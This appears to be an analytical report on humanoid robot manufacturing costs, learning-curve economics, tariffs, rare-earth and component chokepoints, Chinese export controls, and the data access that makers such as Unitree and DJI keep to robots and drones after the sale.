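That advantage shrank in 2026. Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026) calculates that Unitree's quarterly gross margin fell from 58.4% to 50.6% over the first three quarters. Third-quarter revenue rose 70% from a year earlier to 665 million yuan, but net profit fell 17% to 113 million because the company also spent three and a half times as much on research, mostly on AI models. AgiBot reported first-half revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan, against Unitree's 1.15 billion.

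### Where the money goes

Materials made up 82% of Unitree's production costs in 2025, direct labour 8% and factory overheads 10%. Workers still assemble most of the robots by hand, but labour is such a small share of the cost that low wages on the assembly line save little, so making humanoids cheaply requires cheap parts.

The most expensive parts are usually the actuators. Hernández Dalas cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that they account for 40% to 60% of a humanoid's bill of materials. For Unitree's average humanoid, that would mean 20,000 to 30,000 yuan of actuators. The basic G1 has 23 joints, so the actuators would cost very roughly 1,000 yuan ($150) per joint. The rest of the bill covers the battery, the computer, cameras and other sensors, wiring and the frame. Hands can add a lot to the cost, because a hand with several moving fingers needs its own set of small motors.

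Unitree keeps costs down by designing and making its own motors, gear reducers and joint modules, and by using some of the same parts in its humanoids and robot dogs. A start-up that buys finished actuators pays the supplier's costs plus its margin.

SemiAnalysis estimated that a robot arm modelled on the UR5e costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. The UR5e is a widely used arm designed to work beside people, made by the Danish company Universal Robots. In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 humanoid cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them, or 2.8 times as much.

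The SemiAnalysis figure probably understates the cost of doing without China. SemiAnalysis warns that components labelled "Made in USA" still rely heavily on Chinese parts and materials, so an American-built arm still depends on China. But both estimates reflect current supply chains. Non-Chinese makers of small motors and screws have few robot customers, and they would charge less per part if they had orders for a million.

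### How the banks' forecasts turned out

Goldman Sachs reported in early 2024 that the cost of making a humanoid had fallen about 40% within a year, from $50,000–$250,000 to $30,000–$150,000. Its analysts had expected a drop of 15% to 20%. The new range was soon too high, at least for smaller robots. Unitree's humanoids cost an average of about 80,000 yuan ($12,000) to make in 2024, less than half of Goldman's lower figure.

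Bank of America made a similar mistake in 2025. It estimated that the materials for a humanoid would cost about $35,000 by the end of that year and $13,000 to $17,000 between 2030 and 2035. Unitree's entire production cost averaged about $9,200 per humanoid in 2025.

The comparison is a little unfair to the banks, which mostly had in mind adult-sized factory robots with capable hands. Most of the robots Unitree sells are a smaller model that customers use for research and shows. The banks may still be right about the factory robot, but they missed that a much simpler machine would sell first. A falling average price is therefore poor evidence about the cost of a humanoid that can do a job.

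### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published a pattern he had found in aircraft factories: every time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour needed for each one fell by about 20%. Economists have since found similar patterns in many products and usually write the rule, now called Wright's law, as

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b sets how quickly costs fall. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so each doubling cuts the cost by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), which is called the learning rate.

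Suppose the learning rate for humanoids is 15%, so 2^(−b) is 0.85 and b is about 0.234. If the first robot costs 100,000 yuan, the second costs 85,000, the fourth 72,250 and the eighth about 61,400. The cost depends on total output since production began, so a company that has made 1,000 robots has to make another 1,000 to cut the cost by 15%, and then another 2,000 to cut it by 15% again.

If two companies start from the same cost and one has built ten times as many robots as the other, the leader's cost per robot is 10^(−0.234), or about 58%, of its rival's. A government would have to put a tariff of 1 ÷ 0.58 − 1, or about 72%, on the leader's robots to make the two cost buyers the same. Only the ratio matters, so a lead of 10,000 robots to 1,000 has the same effect as a lead of a million to 100,000. Ten to one is a realistic ratio, since AgiBot and Unitree ship thousands of robots for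 every few hundred that an American maker ships.

The result is sensitive to the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Leader's cost as a share of the rival's, with ten times the output | Tariff needed to equalise them |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 79% | 27% |
| 15% | 58% | 72% |
| 20% | 48% | 110% |

The tariff needed also depends heavily on the size of the lead. If the trailing company grows faster and cuts the ratio of cumulative output from ten to three, the tariff required at a 15% learning rate falls from 72% to 29%. This is the best economic case for temporary protection, since a tariff that gives a domestic company enough orders to catch up becomes less necessary as the company does so. If the company never gets the orders, buyers pay more indefinitely.

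Tariffs are also less effective when the leading manufacturer has high profit margins, because they apply to the import price, which the manufacturer can lower. Unitree sold its average humanoid for 166,400 yuan in 2025. Under a 72% tariff, it could cut that price to about 97,000 yuan, leaving the buyer's total unchanged, and still earn a gross margin of 37%.

All this assumes that each company learns only from its own production, but know-how also spreads. Engineers change jobs, competitors take robots apart, suppliers use what they learn from one customer to serve others, and Unitree has published 43 open-source software projects. A simple way to allow for this is to count each company's experience as its own output plus a fraction of everyone else's. In the ten-to-one example, if that fraction is a half, the leader has 10.5 units of experience and the rival has 6. The leader's cost is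 then 88% of the rival's, and a 14% tariff would close the gap. If know-how spreads completely, both companies have 11 units and the gap disappears.

Much of this learning spreads through parts. An American maker that buys Chinese actuators benefits from what the actuator factory has learned from its Chinese customers. A rule that keeps out Chinese parts as well as robots would protect American suppliers but cut American robot makers off from that experience.

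### How good a guess is 15%?

Learning rates are best measured for products whose purpose has changed little over decades. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output since the 1970s, and Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik of MIT found a rate of about 20% for lithium-ion battery cells. The rate for industrial robots is harder to measure because arms vary widely in size and buyers often spend more on installation and programming than on the arm. DJI does not publish its drone costs, and they can't be estimated from its prices, which fell much faster than its costs could have during the price war of 2016.

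Unitree's robot dogs offer a closer comparison. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that the company sold 2,403 of them in 2022. With later sales, the cumulative total was about 5,500 by the end of 2023 and 35,700 by the end of 2025, or 2.7 doublings. The cost per robot dog fell by 39% over the same two years, which implies a learning rate of about 17%. Counting robots sold before 2022 would raise that rate somewhat. The rate was about 24% between 2023 and 2024 but only 11% in the following year, and some of the fall in cost came from selling more of a cheaper model.

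For humanoids, the same method gives a learning rate of 7% or 15%, depending on whether Unitree's robot dogs count as experience. Unitree's cumulative humanoid sales rose from 417 at the end of 2024 to 5,632 a year later, nearly four doublings, while the cost per robot fell by 23%, which gives the 7% rate. The robot dogs use some of the same joints, and if they are included, cumulative output only tripled and the rate is 15%. Unitree's prospectus gives some support for including them, since it attributes part of the humanoids' high margin to components they share with the robot dogs.

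So a 15% learning rate is a plausible guess for humanoids, but it is based on one company and one year. Any rate from 7% to 20% would be reasonable, and over that range the tariff needed to offset a tenfold lead varies from 27% to 110%. If experience with joints is what matters, a company that already makes millions of small motors for drones, electric cars or vacuum cleaners may start much further along the curve than you would guess from its humanoid sales.

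### Costs fall for other reasons too

Wright's law describes how cost and output move together but does not explain why. A robot may become cheaper because its maker has learned to build it more efficiently, operates at a larger scale, pays less for inputs, receives state support or is willing to sell at a loss. Each cause has different consequences for competitors.

Learning in the narrow sense means that workers and engineers get better at the job. Unitree's direct labour cost per robot, dogs and humanoids together, fell from about 3,900 yuan in 2023 to 1,900 in 2025, or about 22% per doubling, close to what Wright found for aircraft. These figures may not include all the pay of Unitree's outsourced workers. The saving of 2,000 yuan is small compared with the cost of a humanoid.

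The savings from scale are different, because a newcomer could match them immediately by building a factory of the same size and finding the customers. Unitree nearly tripled its research spending between 2023 and 2025, yet research fell from 31% of its revenue to 8.5%, compared with an average of 25% for four Chinese competitors in 2025. Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges* reports that the sales volume of Unitree's consumer robot dogs funds research and supports supplier relationships that its industrial models also use. Careful planning also helps. According to KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?*, the company sold 3,551 of the 3,700 robots it produced, and it avoids the unsold stock that crippled 3D Robotics.

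Large-scale automated production of humanoids has hardly begun. At the end of 2025, Unitree's production machinery had a book value of only 11 million yuan ($1.7 million). It plans to spend 209 million yuan, nearly nineteen times as much, on equipment for a new plant. If automation lowers costs the way it did for phones and batteries, most of the reduction is still to come, and companies with enough orders to fill such a plant will benefit first.

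Cheap inputs, which are available to anyone who builds in the right place, probably explain much of SemiAnalysis's 2.2-fold cost difference. At a 15% learning rate, the Chinese producer would need about 29 times the American producer's cumulative output for learning alone to create that gap. Some of the difference must come from lower wages, cheaper materials and a dense network of suppliers, which an American company could not get just by making more robots at home. It could get them by manufacturing in China, as many American drone companies did, but the robots would still come from China.

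Subsidies are easier to examine at Unitree than they were at DJI. The prospectus lists 17.7 million yuan of government grants and 104 million yuan of tax relief for 2025, together about 7% of revenue. Most of the relief reduces tax on profits, and the grants are recorded as other income, so neither lowers the reported cost of making a robot. Unitree's 63% margin on humanoids would be almost the same without them. The accounts do not show aid to Unitree's suppliers or how many customers bought robots with public money, and such support may well be larger.

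A company can sell below cost by charging less than a robot costs to build, or by charging too little to also cover research, sales and administration. None of the Chinese robot makers in the prospectus had a negative gross margin in 2025, so on average each robot sold for more than it cost to build. The price of Insta360's drones, however, fell below the estimated cost of their parts. UBTECH, Leju and the robot-arm maker Dobot all spent more on research, sales and administration than they earned in gross profit. At UBTECH and Leju the shortfall was nearly 30% of revenue. Their investors are funding these losses to gain market share, and a foreign rival needs investors willing to do the same.

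Unitree is in a better position to fight a price war. It raised about 5.9 billion yuan in its share sale and had 7.35 billion yuan in cash at the end of September 2026, enough to build 120,000 humanoids at its 2025 cost. Its shares were trading at 666 yuan in late October, against an issue price of 150.80 (Yicai Global, *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%*, 2026), so it could probably raise more. DJI paid for its price cuts out of existing sales, but Unitree made only 194 million yuan in operating cash in the first nine months of 2026, so it would have to pay for a long price war mainly with its shareholders' money.

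## Which parts depend on one country, and have supplies been cut off?

A supplier that withholds a part can stop a rival's production within weeks, while a price war takes years to weaken a rival. Rare-earth magnets are the robot part most vulnerable to such a cutoff. China makes more than 90% of the world's supply, and since April 2025 it has required export licences for the kinds needed in motors that run hot. Chinese robot makers rely on Japan and Europe for the most precise gears and screws, and on Nvidia for their best onboard computers.

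### Inside a robot's joint

Almost every robot joint is driven by an electric motor with permanent magnets on its spinning part. The motor's turning force, or torque, is roughly proportional to the strength of the magnets' field multiplied by the current in the copper windings. Heat in the windings grows with the square of the current, so a motor with magnets half as strong needs twice the current for the same torque and gives off four times the heat. A machine bolted to the floor can use a bigger motor that runs cooler, but a humanoid has to lift its own arms, so its motors need to be light. Humanoids therefore use neodymium-iron-boron magnets, the strongest kind in wide use. These often contain a little dysprosium or terbium, two rare earths that help the magnet keep its strength when hot.

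The motors themselves are easy to buy, because makers of cars, appliances and factory equipment already use them by the million, but the magnets in them are not. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of world magnet capacity at 90%, with Japan and the United States at 3% each. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, gives a slightly higher figure in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, reporting that China made 94% of sintered magnets (the strong kind, pressed from powder and baked) in 2024, up from about 50% in 2005. China also refined 91% of the rare earths that go into them. It mined a smaller share, 60%, so new mines elsewhere do little good without new refineries and magnet plants.

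Most rotary joints need a reducer to turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Many humanoids use a harmonic reducer, in which the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin steel cup. The plug bends the cup so that its teeth mesh with a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. The ring usually has two more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the motor moves the cup by only two teeth. With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, the joint turns once for every 100 turns of the motor, with nearly 100 times the torque. Few companies make good harmonic reducers because the cup must flex millions of times without cracking.

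Japan's Harmonic Drive is the largest maker of harmonic reducers. Cheung's *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025) puts its share of the international market at 80%, and *Sinew*, The Body Problem's essay on robot supply chains, puts it at about 85%, made in plants in Japan, Germany and Massachusetts. Both figures look out of date. The Body Problem also reports that the Chinese maker Leaderdrive, with perhaps 30% of the Chinese market, may already outsell Harmonic Drive there. If so, and if China buys about half the world's harmonic reducers, as it does industrial robots, Harmonic Drive's world share can hardly be above 65%, even if it supplies the whole market outside China.

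Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body. Harmonic reducers serve 14 of them, and most of the others push instead of turning. For heavy loads, actuators that push usually use a planetary roller screw, in which threaded rollers between a screw and its nut share the load. Cheung cites a Chinese brokerage's finding that Japanese and European firms held about 90% of China's market for these screws in 2022. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes the screws as a more acute bottleneck than harmonic reducers, because they have few makers, long lead times and hardly any substitutes.

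Bearings carry the joint's load, an encoder measures its angle, and a driver board controls the current to the motor. McKinsey estimates that China has 40% of capacity for precision bearings, Japan 25% and Germany 20%. For encoders and position sensors, China has 40%, Japan 30% and Germany 15%. For driver boards and power electronics, China has 30%, Japan 20% and South Korea 15%.

These figures are harder to check than the one for magnets, because no official body publishes comparable shares. They are all multiples of five, so they are probably estimates. The nearest official evidence suggests that China's precision engineering is weaker than they imply. The Body Problem reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in November 2025 that China imported about 70% of its precision actuators and 90% of its ball screws. Both sets of figures could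 be right, since a country can hold 40% of world capacity for bearings and still import the best ones.

### Hands, force sensors, batteries and computers

Hands use smaller versions of the same parts as joints, and more of them. Third-generation Optimus hands have 50 actuators, nearly twice as many as the rest of the robot. No outside company has become the standard supplier of hands, so robot makers mostly design their own. A Chinese industry ranking cited by MERICS puts American companies ahead of Chinese ones in hands. For motors, reducers, screws and sensors, the same ranking gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C.

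A robot needs force sensors in its wrists to handle objects without crushing them. The best kind measures forces along three axes and twisting around each, and the American company ATI leads that market. According to Cheung, Chinese makers such as Kunwei are growing, but their sensors are less sensitive and less able to survive overloads. Every sensor needs careful calibration, and carmakers haven't bought enough of them to create a mass industry. Touch sensors for fingertips come mostly from start-ups, and no design has become standard yet.

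Batteries, by contrast, come from an enormous industry created by electric cars. China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion cells, but LG Energy Solution and Samsung SDI of South Korea and Panasonic of Japan also produce them at scale. Onboard computers are most often Nvidia's Jetson modules, which are small and run AI models inside the robot. Qualcomm, another American company, has launched a rival chip, and Tesla adapts the computer from its cars.

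The times in the table are rough judgements, since nobody publishes comparable ones.

| Part | Main suppliers | Country shares | Time to build an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | Many, through cars and appliances | Widely spread | Months |
| Rare-earth magnet | Chinese producers | China 90–94%, Japan 3%, US 3% | Many years at scale |
| Harmonic reducer | Harmonic Drive, Leaderdrive | Japan probably 65% or less | Several years |
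| Planetary roller screw | Ewellix, Rollvis, Rexroth, THK, NSK | Japan and Europe 90% of Chinese market (2022) | Several years |
| Precision bearing | Japanese, German and Chinese firms | China 40%, Japan 25%, Germany 20% | Months for standard grades |
| Encoder | Japanese, German and Chinese firms | China 40%, Japan 30%, Germany 15% | A year or so to adapt |
| Driver board | Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics, Texas Instruments for the chips | China 30%, Japan 20%, South Korea 15% | Months |
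| Six-axis force sensor | ATI, OnRobot, Kunwei | US leads | Years to add capacity |
| Battery | CATL, LG, Panasonic, Samsung SDI | China over 75% of cells | About half a year |
| Onboard computer | Nvidia, Qualcomm | US leads | Months for the chip, longer for software |

### What counts as a chokepoint

A part is a chokepoint if one country makes most of it, buyers would need a long time to replace that supply, and they cannot store enough to cover the wait. A large market share does not by itself let a country stop production elsewhere.

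Magnets clearly meet the first two conditions, but they nearly fail the last because they are small and keep for years. Even if each humanoid contained 4 kilograms of magnets, a generous allowance, the roughly 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026 would have needed about 150 tonnes. That is less than a thousandth of the 200,000 tonnes or more that the world makes in a year. A company building 1,000 robots would need 4 tonnes, which fits in a truck. But magnets are shaped for a particular motor, so a start-up that redesigns its joints every year can't safely buy several years' supply. It would also have to buy any stockpile from the country that controls the exports.

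Chinese robot makers, in turn, depend on imported screws and reducers. These would take years to replace, but they are steel parts that store well, and their makers are spread across Japan, Germany, Switzerland and Sweden. A single government could disrupt the supply, but stopping it would take several acting together, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands did to restrict exports of chip-making machines.

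Dependence on foreign parts also varies with the kind of robot. Unitree's joints mostly use planetary gears, a simpler design that the company makes itself, so an embargo on Japanese reducers would do little to its small humanoids. It would hurt makers of precise factory robots much more. Foreign parts therefore matter most for the robots that would have to do paid work, a market China has yet to win.

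SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that Unitree's G1 no longer contained American components, while MERICS finds the Chinese robot industry dependent on Nvidia's chips and software. The SemiAnalysis claim is plausible for the basic G1, which has an ordinary eight-core processor, but the laboratory version can carry an Nvidia Jetson. MERICS was describing the whole industry, including how it develops its robots. Unitree, for example, trains its robots in complex movements with Isaac Lab, an Nvidia simulation tool. It was also among the first companies to receive the newest Jetson module, along with AgiBot, UBTECH, Galbot and EngineAI. If Nvidia stopped selling to China, the G1s already sold would still work, but Unitree would find it harder to train later models to do new things.

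Nvidia is a weaker chokepoint because Chinese companies can stockpile its modules, though these age quickly, and can switch to domestic chips if they rewrite their software. The United States has not used this power over robots. MERICS notes that US export controls have concentrated on data-centre chips but could yet extend to modules like Jetson.

### The machines that make the parts

Reducers, screws and bearings must be ground to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, so a country that wants to make them first needs grinding machines. The United States is weak in building these. American factories build everyday mills and lathes in volume, but Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, could not confirm any volume builder of precision grinders or of grinders for small gears, the machines a reducer factory would need. Sun calculates that the United States imported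 $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it bought in 2025. Its imports of gear-making machines rose 76.7% in the first nine months of 2026.

The Body Problem is more optimistic, putting American production of grinding machines at about $1.1 billion and imports at roughly $140 million in 2024. Sun puts grinder imports at $440 million in 2025. The two probably use different categories, and even if American factories make most grinders, the most precise ones may still come from abroad.

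Most of the suppliers are American allies. Germany, Taiwan and Japan sell the United States the most grinding machines by value, while China sells it only about $7 million worth a year. China also depends on foreign suppliers. Fanuc and Mitsubishi of Japan and Siemens of Germany still control 69% of its market for computer-controlled machining, which leaves Chinese firms at most 31%, far below the 80% Beijing wanted. As with screws, both the United States and China rely on a few American allies for machine tools and could not replace them quickly.

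On October 28, 2026 the White House declared that imports of robotics and industrial machinery threaten national security. It set no tariffs and gave itself until April 26, 2027 to negotiate. Tariffs on machine tools would fall mainly on Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and would raise the cost of any American factory meant to replace Chinese parts.

### Supplies that China has cut off

The clearest case of a supply being cut off is the drone maker Skydio's batteries, which should have been easy to replace. On October 10, 2024, China sanctioned Skydio over American arms sales to Taiwan, where Skydio's customers included the fire service. Chinese officials then visited its battery supplier, a Dongguan factory owned by the Japanese company TDK, and told it to stop selling to Skydio. Adam Bry, Skydio's chief executive, told customers that each new drone would come with only one battery.

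Battery cells are not a global chokepoint, because Korean and Japanese companies make them in huge numbers. But they were a chokepoint for Skydio, whose drones needed a particular pack from a particular factory. National market shares therefore may not show the risk to a single company. The factory was in China, and its Japanese parent company could not protect Skydio's order.

China's restrictions on drone parts reached Ukraine more gradually. From September 1, 2023, China required export licences for certain drone engines, cameras, lasers and radio equipment. In December 2024, Bloomberg reported that Chinese manufacturers had begun limiting sales of motors, batteries and flight controllers to buyers in the United States and Europe, some of whom supplied Ukraine. Ukrainian workshops paid more, waited longer and bought through middlemen in other countries. They also began making more of their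 own frames, motors and electronics, though many of the magnets and battery cells they used still came from China.

Ukraine kept producing drones and comfortably passed its 2024 target of one million. Small drones use generic parts that hundreds of factories sell, and a government finds it hard to follow each box through a chain of traders. Skydio could not get parts this way because it had only one approved battery and was on a sanctions list. A humanoid maker would be closer to Skydio's position, since its actuators are usually custom-made and its supplier knows who is buying.

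The broadest cut in supplies began on April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, when China started requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing some of them. The IEA reports that exports fell sharply in April and May, and that some carmakers reduced output or briefly closed plants. China eventually granted licences and volumes recovered, but magnets from outside China still sold at a significant premium.

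Tesla was among the companies that had to wait. Elon Musk told investors that month that "Optimus was affected" by the magnet restrictions because the actuators in its arms use permanent magnets, according to Adamas Intelligence (2025), a research firm that follows these metals. *Elon Musk says Tesla will have 'thousands' of Optimus robots* (McKenna, 2025) reports that a Shanghai export lawyer expected licences for American buyers to take at least six months. Musk still promised thousands of robots by the end of the year.

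Tesla built only hundreds of robots in 2025, by outside counts, against a goal of 5,000, but the magnets are unlikely to be the main reason. Exports were recovering by the summer, and Musk had an interest in naming a cause outside the company. The episode still shows that a licence can hold up a robot programme for months, though Tesla has never disclosed how many months it lost.

By 2026 the restrictions had become selective. Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, found that China exported more magnets in the first half of the year than ever before, while holding back sales to the United States and, from January, to Japan. That month China also tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses. Chinese state media reported that Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell 82% over the half-year, in an item listed with Global Times'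 *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). State media have reason to stress Japan's dependence, but a fall is consistent with Hsiao's customs data. The restrictions on Japan matter for robots because it is one of the few other countries that make these magnets, and its companies also supply many of the best reducers and bearings.

### How a licence works

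The Chinese seller applies to the Ministry of Commerce for the licence, using evidence from the foreign buyer. The application includes the contract, a technical description of the goods and a statement of the final user and purpose. The ministry has 45 working days to decide, but may take longer over cases that involve national security.

Customs then makes its own check. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), the ministry's April rule, requires exporters to declare whether their goods are on the control list and give the goods' code. If officers doubt the declaration, they hold the shipment while they investigate. Since June 2025, exporters in this position have had seven working days to produce contracts and technical reports, according to SMM's *General Administration of Customs Issues Announcement on Querying Suspected Controlled Goods* (2025). These checks can therefore delay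 a magnet for weeks even if it needs no licence.

China checks end use to keep the goods from foreign armed forces. It wanted assurance that Tesla's magnets were not for military purposes, "which obviously they're not," Musk said. "They're just going into a ..." That promise is easier to make for a car than for a general-purpose robot, whose owner can decide later what it does. A company that sells some robots to the Pentagon has a harder problem, because China bans exports of all such dual-use goods to American military users.

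The April rule covers neodymium magnets only if they contain dysprosium or terbium. SMM's *China Issues FAQs Clarifying Control Scope of Rare Earth Dual-Use Items* (2025) reports the ministry's guidance that simple shaped magnets need a licence while finished motors do not. A Californian company that winds its own motors has to wait for a licence to import the magnets, but it can import a complete Chinese motor containing the same magnets without one. Whether or not Beijing intended this, the rule gives foreign robot makers a reason to buy finished actuators from China and leave the more valuable work there.

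China announced a much wider set of controls in October 2025 and suspended them a month later as part of a trade truce. According to the law firm Pillsbury, one would have required a Chinese licence for goods made and traded entirely outside China if they contained listed magnets in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. The rule also covered parts and assemblies, so a Japanese company shipping an actuator to an American robot maker could have needed permission from Beijing. The truce was due to end on November 10, 2026, but China extended it by two months the day before, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports.

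| Chinese control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 licensing | Seven rare earths, and samarium-cobalt magnets or neodymium magnets with dysprosium or terbium | In force |
| February 2025 licensing | Certain tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium products | In force |
| December 2024 ban on US military users | All dual-use goods | In force |
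| December 2024 ban on sales to the US | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Suspended to January 27, 2027 |
| January 2026 curbs on Japan | Dual-use goods | Still restricting magnets in July 2026 |
| October 2025 licensing | Five more rare earths, equipment and know-how for making magnets, battery materials | Suspended to January 10, 2027 |
| October 2025 rule on foreign-made goods | Products made abroad with Chinese rare earths or technology | Suspended to January 10, 2027 |

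Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) confirms that the April licensing controls, which held up Tesla, never stopped, so reports of a "suspension" can mislead. The date for gallium and related materials comes from Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

### Stockpiles, new plants and other ways out

A stockpile is the quickest response to a cutoff. The United States is building a $12 billion reserve of critical materials, which would hold about 60 days' supply according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's robotics ambitions rest on the knife-edge of US-China trade relations*. That would have covered the worst of the 2025 shortage, which lasted through April and May, but it is not enough time to build a magnet plant. Tesla would also have to compete for the reserve with every other manufacturer that needed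 it.

Storing magnets and their ingredients costs little compared with the damage a shortage can do. The IEA estimates that holding a year's supply for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million, while full enforcement of the October 2025 rules would put $6.5 trillion of production a year at risk. The larger figure is best read as an upper limit, because it counts the full value of cars and other products that contain a magnet and assumes that none can be made another way. Losing even a thousandth of that production would still cost more than 30 times as much as holding the stockpile.

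New magnet plants would solve the problem more permanently but will take much longer. Even with their planned expansions, plants outside China will meet well below 20% of demand outside China in 2035, according to the IEA. Governments and companies have announced further projects, but planned output of metals, alloys and magnets equals only about a third of planned mining output. The United States has gone furthest in guaranteeing a market. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to back a second magnet factory for the American mining company MP Materials, with a floor price for its metal and assured buyers for its magnets.

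Equipment is part of the reason for the delay. To save dysprosium, magnet makers spread it along the edges of the crystals inside the magnet, a technique called grain boundary diffusion. The IEA found only one supplier of the equipment outside China, and its price is reportedly more than ten times the Chinese price. China's suspended October controls also cover this kind of equipment, so if reinstated they could slow the building of plants that would reduce dependence on China.

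The IEA puts the full cost of an independent rare-earth supply chain at about $60 billion over ten years, with nearly half going to refining and a third to magnet factories. Buyers could probably bear the higher prices, since a tripling of rare-earth prices would add about 0.1% to the cost of a car. The percentage increase would be larger for a humanoid, which has dozens of motors and a lower price, but it would be small compared with the savings from higher-volume production.

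Motors without rare earths are a poor fit for robot arms. Ferrite, the cheap ceramic in fridge magnets, stores roughly a tenth as much magnetic energy for its volume, so a ferrite motor has to be bigger or run hotter. A wheeled base could carry the extra weight, but a wrist could not. Using less dysprosium and terbium is more promising. A joint that stays cool enough can use a neodymium magnet without either, which needs no licence under the April 2025 rule, though China could extend the rule to cover these magnets too. Japan offers some evidence that cutting use works. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japanese government and industry together cut demand for rare earths by 30%.

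Allied suppliers can already replace many Chinese gears, screws, bearings and sensors, though at a higher price. Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the Atlas humanoid, is developing actuators with Hyundai Mobis, a South Korean car-parts company. McKinsey describes a large automotive supplier that went from no humanoid business to being a key actuator maker in under two years. But a Korean or Japanese actuator still needs magnets, and Japanese companies face Chinese curbs of their own. Allied suppliers also sell to China's robot makers. One of the partnerships signed by the supplier McKinsey describes is with Leju, and Bosch's investment arm has a joint venture with Galbot.

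Tesla could buy from allied suppliers, but by most accounts it has used Chinese suppliers for much of Optimus. The Body Problem collects reports that Sanhua supplies its linear actuators, Tuopu its rotary joints, Leaderdrive its reducers and Xinjian its roller screws, although Tesla has not confirmed them. In February 2026, five of Tesla's Chinese suppliers won approval to build component factories in Thailand. The factories would move assembly out of China, but Chinese companies would own them, and magnets containing dysprosium or terbium would still need a licence if they were sent there from China.

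The Body Problem concludes that the main American problem is cost and volume, and that access to parts matters less. The evidence supports this for reducers, bearings and motors, which companies can buy outside China if they pay more. Magnets are the exception, because for several years there will not be enough of them outside China at any price.

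## What can a manufacturer see or do through a robot it has sold?

Most robot makers stay connected to their machines after the sale. The connection can send reports on the robot's condition, and sometimes pictures and sound, to the maker's servers, and it can deliver new software to the robot. Published tests of DJI's drones have found many security flaws but no proof that the company sends customers' pictures to China. Researchers found an undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's robots, and found that a Unitree humanoid sent reports to outside servers every five minutes and gave its owner no way to opt out.

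### From the robot's sensors to the maker

A robot that moves among people has to collect a lot of information to work. Unitree's G1 has a depth camera, a laser scanner, two microphones and a satellite-positioning receiver, and it builds a map of the space around it. Sensors in its joints record position, turning force and temperature. Most of this data can stay on board, because the robot would fall over if it had to wait for a distant server before correcting its balance.

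Some of the data a robot collects leaves it in ordinary use. An owner who watches the camera from a phone while away from home often gets the video through the maker's server. A robot that answers spoken questions may send the speech to a server that runs a language model. Many robots also send regular reports on how they are running, called telemetry, whether or not the owner has asked for anything.

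Telemetry can identify people even if it contains no pictures. DJI drones broadcast an identification code in flight, and according to *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (2022), DJI can match that code to the buyer's account, and so to a name and email address.

Recordings from customers' robots would also help to train AI models, since robot makers are short of data on touch and movement. It is unclear whether any maker uses them this way, because testers can measure the data leaving a robot but cannot see what the maker does with it. The telemetry that researchers captured from the G1 would be little use for training, because it included joint readings only once every five minutes, and a model learning to grasp needs them many times a second.

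### From the maker back to the robot

The owner's phone app often sends commands through the maker's server, which checks who sent them and passes them on to the robot. If that check fails, a stranger can gain access to the robot. Some makers also install software that lets an engineer log in to a robot and repair it remotely. Anyone who logs in this way can usually see through the robot's cameras and make it move.

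Firmware updates give a maker the most power, because they can change anything the robot does. A well-designed robot installs an update only if it carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the maker's secret key can produce. This stops outsiders from installing their own software, but it does not restrain the maker or anyone who can give the maker orders. In its *DJI Security Assessment* (2026), the Florida security firm OnDefend reports that two DJI controllers resisted all its attempts to alter their firmware, though DJI can still alter it through an update.

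Updates also repair flaws. An owner who refuses them is safer from the maker and less safe from everyone else.

### Four kinds of risk

A maker's access to a robot can harm its owner in four ways. The maker may have been careless, for example by using a weak password or a server that doesn't check who is connecting. It may have built in a way to reach the robot and hidden it from customers. A government may lawfully compel the maker to hand over data or use its access, even if the maker means no harm. An outsider, such as a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, may break in without the maker's help.

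These risks overlap. Outsiders usually get in through a mistake or a hidden access route. By ordering the maker to cooperate, a government can use any access the maker has, including access that customers know about and agreed to.

Concern about government orders to Chinese companies centres on the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep any secrets they learn from it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank that supports the US restrictions on DJI, argues that Chinese law obliges private companies to give Beijing the data they collect whenever it asks. Article 7 is vaguer, and does not list what a company must provide or explain how one could refuse.

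The foundation gives no example of Beijing using the law to get data from DJI. But a company that received such an order would probably have to keep it secret, so the lack of examples proves little. Testing a drone would not show whether a company had obeyed, because the company could copy the data from its own servers.

### What testers found in DJI's drones

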